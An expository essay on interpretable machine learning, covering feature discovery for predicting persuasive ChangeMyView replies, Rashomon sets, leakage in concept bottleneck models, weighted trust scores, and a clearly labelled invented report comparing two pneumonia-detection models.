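In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) predicted which of two replies in an online debate changed somebody's mind. The debates come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change it. A language model compared exchanges in pairs and named the differences, which the researchers grouped into 29 features such as "concrete illustrations" and "confrontational tone". Sixteen of these passed a reliability check. A language model that read a sample of the debates proposed another 42 features.

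The table shows accuracy on 800 new pairs of replies, where guessing would score 50%.

| Features | What they are | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of the reply | 59.3% | 55.9–62.8% |
| 16 | From comparisons, reliable ones only | 62.1% | 58.9–65.5% |
| 29 | From comparisons, all | 62.6% | 59.4–66.0% |
| 42 | From a sample of debates | 59.9% | 56.5–63.3% |
| 3,072 | Numbers from a text-embedding model | 61.6% | 58.3–65.0% |
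| 3,205 | Designed by earlier researchers | 63.8% | 60.4–67.0% |

A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as accurate with fewer features. The models with 1, 16, 29 and 3,205 features are on it. The other two are not, because the 29-feature model is more accurate than both and uses fewer features. Accuracy rises by 2.9 points from 1 feature to 16, by half a point from 16 to 29, and by 1.1 points from 29 to 3,205. Someone who wants a readable model would probably choose the one with 16 features.

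The intervals all overlap, so the exact order is uncertain. Some features are also easier to interpret than others. Anyone can check the length of a reply, but the 3,072 numbers from the embedding model have no names.

### Effective dimension at equal counts

Arnaudo and colleagues also used the participation ratio to measure how varied each set of features was. Comparing whole sets would have been unfair because larger sets tend to score higher. Suppose that every pair of features in a set has a correlation of 0.2. The participation ratio of n such features is

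n / (1 + 0.04(n − 1))

This gives 10 for a set of 16 features and 15.9 for a set of 42, although the two sets are equally redundant. Accuracy can also change with the number of features, so the researchers drew random subsets of the same size from each set and averaged the results.

Sixteen features from the comparisons filled six to eight effective dimensions, depending on how the language model scored them. Sixteen features proposed by a language model that had not seen any debates filled only about four. The set of 42 also had a high effective dimension, but it was the least accurate at almost every size. With 16 features, it was 4.2 points less accurate than the reliable set. The average gap across all sizes tested was 3.6 points, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

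Matching the sets by size makes it less likely that the larger set's high dimension came from its size, or its low accuracy from having too many features to fit. The researchers' explanation, that some of the variety had nothing to do with persuasion, is therefore more likely. But random subsets measure a set's average quality, whereas a person who could keep only 16 of the 42 features would try to pick the best ones.

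### Choosing the simplest of many good models

Many different models often predict about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define the Rashomon set as all the models that satisfy

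error(model) ≤ error(best model) + ε

Here ε is a small tolerance, typically equivalent to losing 1% to 3% of accuracy. The error can include a penalty for size.

Rudin (2025) argues for choosing the simplest model in the set in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. If many complex models do equally well, small changes to a good model barely reduce its accuracy, and some of the changed versions are likely to be simpler. This happens most when outcomes are partly random, as with loan defaults or reoffending. Complex models then fit chance patterns in the training data and lose their advantage on new cases.

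Rudin cites Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models and found that those with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed equally well. His scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connections. This is good evidence that extra complexity did not help, but 27 characteristics are far more than the seven or so items that people can supposedly keep in mind.

A frontier can also make simple models look worse than they are. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Rudin replies that Breiman was judging a method from 1984 that builds trees by rules of thumb, and that modern computers can find more accurate small trees. A point on the frontier therefore shows the accuracy one method achieved at that size, which may not be the best possible.

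Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems. In a problem without noise, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, a more complex network can keep improving, and the simplest model may be much worse.

The simplest qualifying model also depends on the tolerance. In the debate results, the best accuracy is 63.8%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, only the model with 3,205 features qualifies. With two points, the simplest qualifying model has 16 features, and with five points it has one feature. Researchers should choose the tolerance before they see the results, and base it on how much harm an extra error would do.

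Hsu and colleagues prove that the limit on how much a decision tree can reveal about its training data grows with its number of final branches, so small trees protect privacy better. But attackers can often change a simple model's answer by altering one or two inputs. Keeping several different models helps, because an attack designed for one may fail on another. In Hsu and colleagues' tests, the more a tree's predictions differed from the best tree's, the better it resisted attacks designed for the best tree. Publishing many varied trees, however, made it easier to reconstruct the training data.

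The choice of model can also affect individuals. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes searching the Rashomon set for less discriminatory models, and the least discriminatory one need not be the simplest. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that two equally accurate models may explain the same prediction differently, so a defendant who reads the simplest model's explanation learns only how that model works.

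### Meaningless concepts that predict well

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that scores an input on named concepts and bases its decision on those scores. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include "black mask across the eyes" and "white breast". For each species, the model multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. In principle, a person can read the reasons for a decision from the list of concepts.

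The names can be misleading because a score is a number that can carry information unrelated to its concept. Researchers call this information leakage. Suppose the underlying network describes each image with two numbers, x and y, and the right answer depends only on x. The model has two "concepts" whose scores are random mixtures of these numbers:

- "striped wings" = x + 2y
- "long beak" = 3x − y

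The final layer can recover x exactly by adding the first score to twice the second and dividing by 7, whatever the concepts are named.

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) proves an upper limit on the average squared error when a model uses random concepts to copy any linear classifier. If the network represents an image with d numbers and the model has k random concepts, the limit is proportional to 1 − k/d. With 512 numbers, 256 random concepts halve the limit, and 512 reduce it to zero. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts mean anything if the final layer can use enough of them.

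To fix this, they cap the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the number of non-zero weights in the final layer divided by the number of classes. If three species use 4, 5 and 6 concepts, the NEC is 5. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5 because people can easily check five concepts.

They also built a model, VLG-CBM. A language model suggests concepts for each class, an object detector looks for them in the training images, and the concept layer learns from what the detector finds. The table compares VLG-CBM at an NEC of 5 with an earlier method, LF-CBM, and with an untrained layer of random concepts. CLIP is a network that matches images to text.

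| Images and underlying network | Random concepts | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| 200 bird species, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| 200 bird species, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

The cap makes the random concepts detectable in the first three rows but not in the last, where they beat LF-CBM by 15 points and come within eight points of the ordinary network's 76.7%. This ResNet-18 had already learned to recognise the same species, so even a few random mixtures of its numbers may be informative.

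To test the common practice of showing only a model's five most important concepts, the researchers also deleted all the others for each bird species. This changed 49% of LF-CBM's decisions and 0.1% of VLG-CBM's. VLG-CBM's decisions were bound to change little because it already used only about five concepts per species. But the LF-CBM result shows that a short list can leave out much of what drives a decision.

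VLG-CBM had a low NEC, but its accuracy still fell to 69.8%, the same as the ordinary network's, when the researchers tested it on the same kinds of bird against different backgrounds.

### Criticism of the cap

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a leak that the cap does not stop. VLG-CBM looks for each concept only in images of the classes to which the language model assigned it. If "black mask" is assigned to just one species, learning to predict that label is nearly the same as learning to recognise the species.

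To test this, they replaced the concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza" and trained VLG-CBM as usual. The model nearly matched the ordinary network's accuracy on birds while using only one or two concepts per prediction. The original paper's random baseline could not detect this problem because its concept layer was untrained. A baseline has to go through the same training as the model it checks.

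When De Santis and colleagues changed the procedure to look for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped for both real and random concepts, and real concepts did only slightly better than random ones at low counts. They also proposed the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which is how many concepts it takes to account for 95% of a decision. If five concepts contribute 5, 3, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first three make up 95% of the total, so the NCC is 3, while all five count towards the NEC. A model can have many concepts for a varied class and still have a low NCC, as long as each decision depends on few of them.

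The choice of count affects the results. On images of skin lesions, their method reached 72.8% accuracy at an NCC of 5 and 69.4% at an NEC of 5. On birds, it beat random phrases at an NCC of 3 to 5 but had little advantage at 10 or more. They conclude that a cap reduces leakage without eliminating it. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) similarly found that sparsity lowers the accuracy of random concepts but cannot prevent a model from using concepts that belong to other classes.

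Leakage also varies between datasets. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) reports that VLG-CBM largely avoided it on one dataset but had 92% leakage on photographs of celebrities. Even a leakage score near zero can be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters: Synthetic Benchmarks for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), one model had almost no leakage because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

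The level of the cap matters too. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares methods at an NEC of about 30. The comparison is fair, but it leaves more room for leakage than a cap of 5, and its accuracies are not comparable with those in the table above.

### One score for trust

Some researchers combine several properties into one trust score, which makes choosing a model easier. The table gives a numerical version of Steinle's example, in which a ranking depends on the weights. It shows two weighted averages of the eight DecodingTrust scores, three of which measure kinds of robustness.

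| Model | All eight weighted equally | Robustness 20% each, others 8% each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 74.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.5 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4 | 69.2 | 71.9 |

GPT-4 overtakes Llama-2 once robustness has more than about 54% of the total weight. (Steinle's equal-weight scores are slightly higher, because the rounded weights add up to 104%.)

Equal weights also favor some properties over others. Robustness gets three eighths of the total because the test suite divides it into three scores. If robustness counted as one property out of six, Llama-2's lead over GPT-4 would grow from 5.5 points to 12.6.

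Steinle proposes preference sampling, which draws many random sets of weights for the properties being compared and records how often each model comes first. Users can make the draw favour some properties. With no preference, Llama-2 came first in 56% of draws, but when the draw favoured robustness, GPT-4 came first in 81%, which shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. A model's score is the share of draws in which it comes first, so a score of 56% doesn't mean that the model is 56% trustworthy. The score also depends on which other models are compared, and a model that always comes second scores zero. On another test suite, the model Ernie ranked second by averaging but scored 0.0% by preference sampling.

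An alternative that needs no weights is to discard only models that another model beats on every property. This rule removed just one of the eight DecodingTrust models.

In any weighted average, a high score on one property can offset a low score on another. Llama-2 had the highest equal-weight score despite scoring only 40.6 for machine ethics. A hospital or court could instead set a minimum for each property it needs. Adding sparsity to a weighted average would make it worse, because using fewer features could then offset a model's unfair decisions.

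### A worked report on two invented models

Models A and B and all the numbers below are invented. Both are concept bottleneck models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from named findings such as "cloudy patch in the lower lung". Half the X-rays in each accuracy test show pneumonia, so guessing scores 50%.

| Line of the report | Model A | Model B | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at familiar hospitals | 86% | 87% | They do about equally well on familiar data |
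| Accuracy at a new hospital | 73% | 82% | B copes better with this change |
| NCC: concepts that make up 95% of a decision, on average | 4 | 19 | A gives doctors fewer concepts to read |
| Range over five training seeds, familiar hospitals | 84–88% | 85–89% | The one-point difference could be luck |
| Range over five training seeds, new hospital | 66–79% | 80–84% | B's lead there is unlikely to be luck |
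| Random baseline: accuracy at familiar hospitals after training with meaningless concepts | 85% | 70% | A's accuracy is no evidence that its concepts are real |
| Faithfulness: how often editing a finding out of an X-ray lowers its concept's score | 54% | 88% | B's scores usually respond to the named finding |
| Outcome: pneumonia cases that doctors miss when using the model at the new hospital | 15% | 11% | Doctors miss fewer cases with B than with A |

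Someone who saw only the accuracy on familiar data and the number of concepts would choose A, as the simpler of two equally good models. B looks better on the other lines. A's accuracy falls at the new hospital, and A does almost as well with meaningless concepts as with its own, so its four concepts may stand for something else, such as the hospital.

The faithfulness line is needed because the final layer of a concept bottleneck model is easy to read, but the part that scores the concepts is still a black box. If A's scores moved up or down at random after an edit, they would fall half the time, so 54% is close to chance. B's 88% doesn't show that every concept is sound, so a doctor would want the result for each one.

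The outcome line needs a comparison with doctors who have no model. Suppose they miss 14% of cases, and each of the three groups includes 2,000 patients with pneumonia. The three-point drop in missed cases with B is then unlikely to be chance, while the one-point rise with A could be. The hospital must also check false alarms, since doctors could miss fewer cases by diagnosing pneumonia more often. To learn whether B is fair, the hospital must compare missed cases and false alarms between groups of patients.

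The report doesn't show that doctors understand A better than B. Showing that would require testing how well doctors predict or correct each model. If A had matched B at the new hospital, on the random baseline, in the faithfulness test and in missed cases, its shorter list would have been a good reason to choose it.
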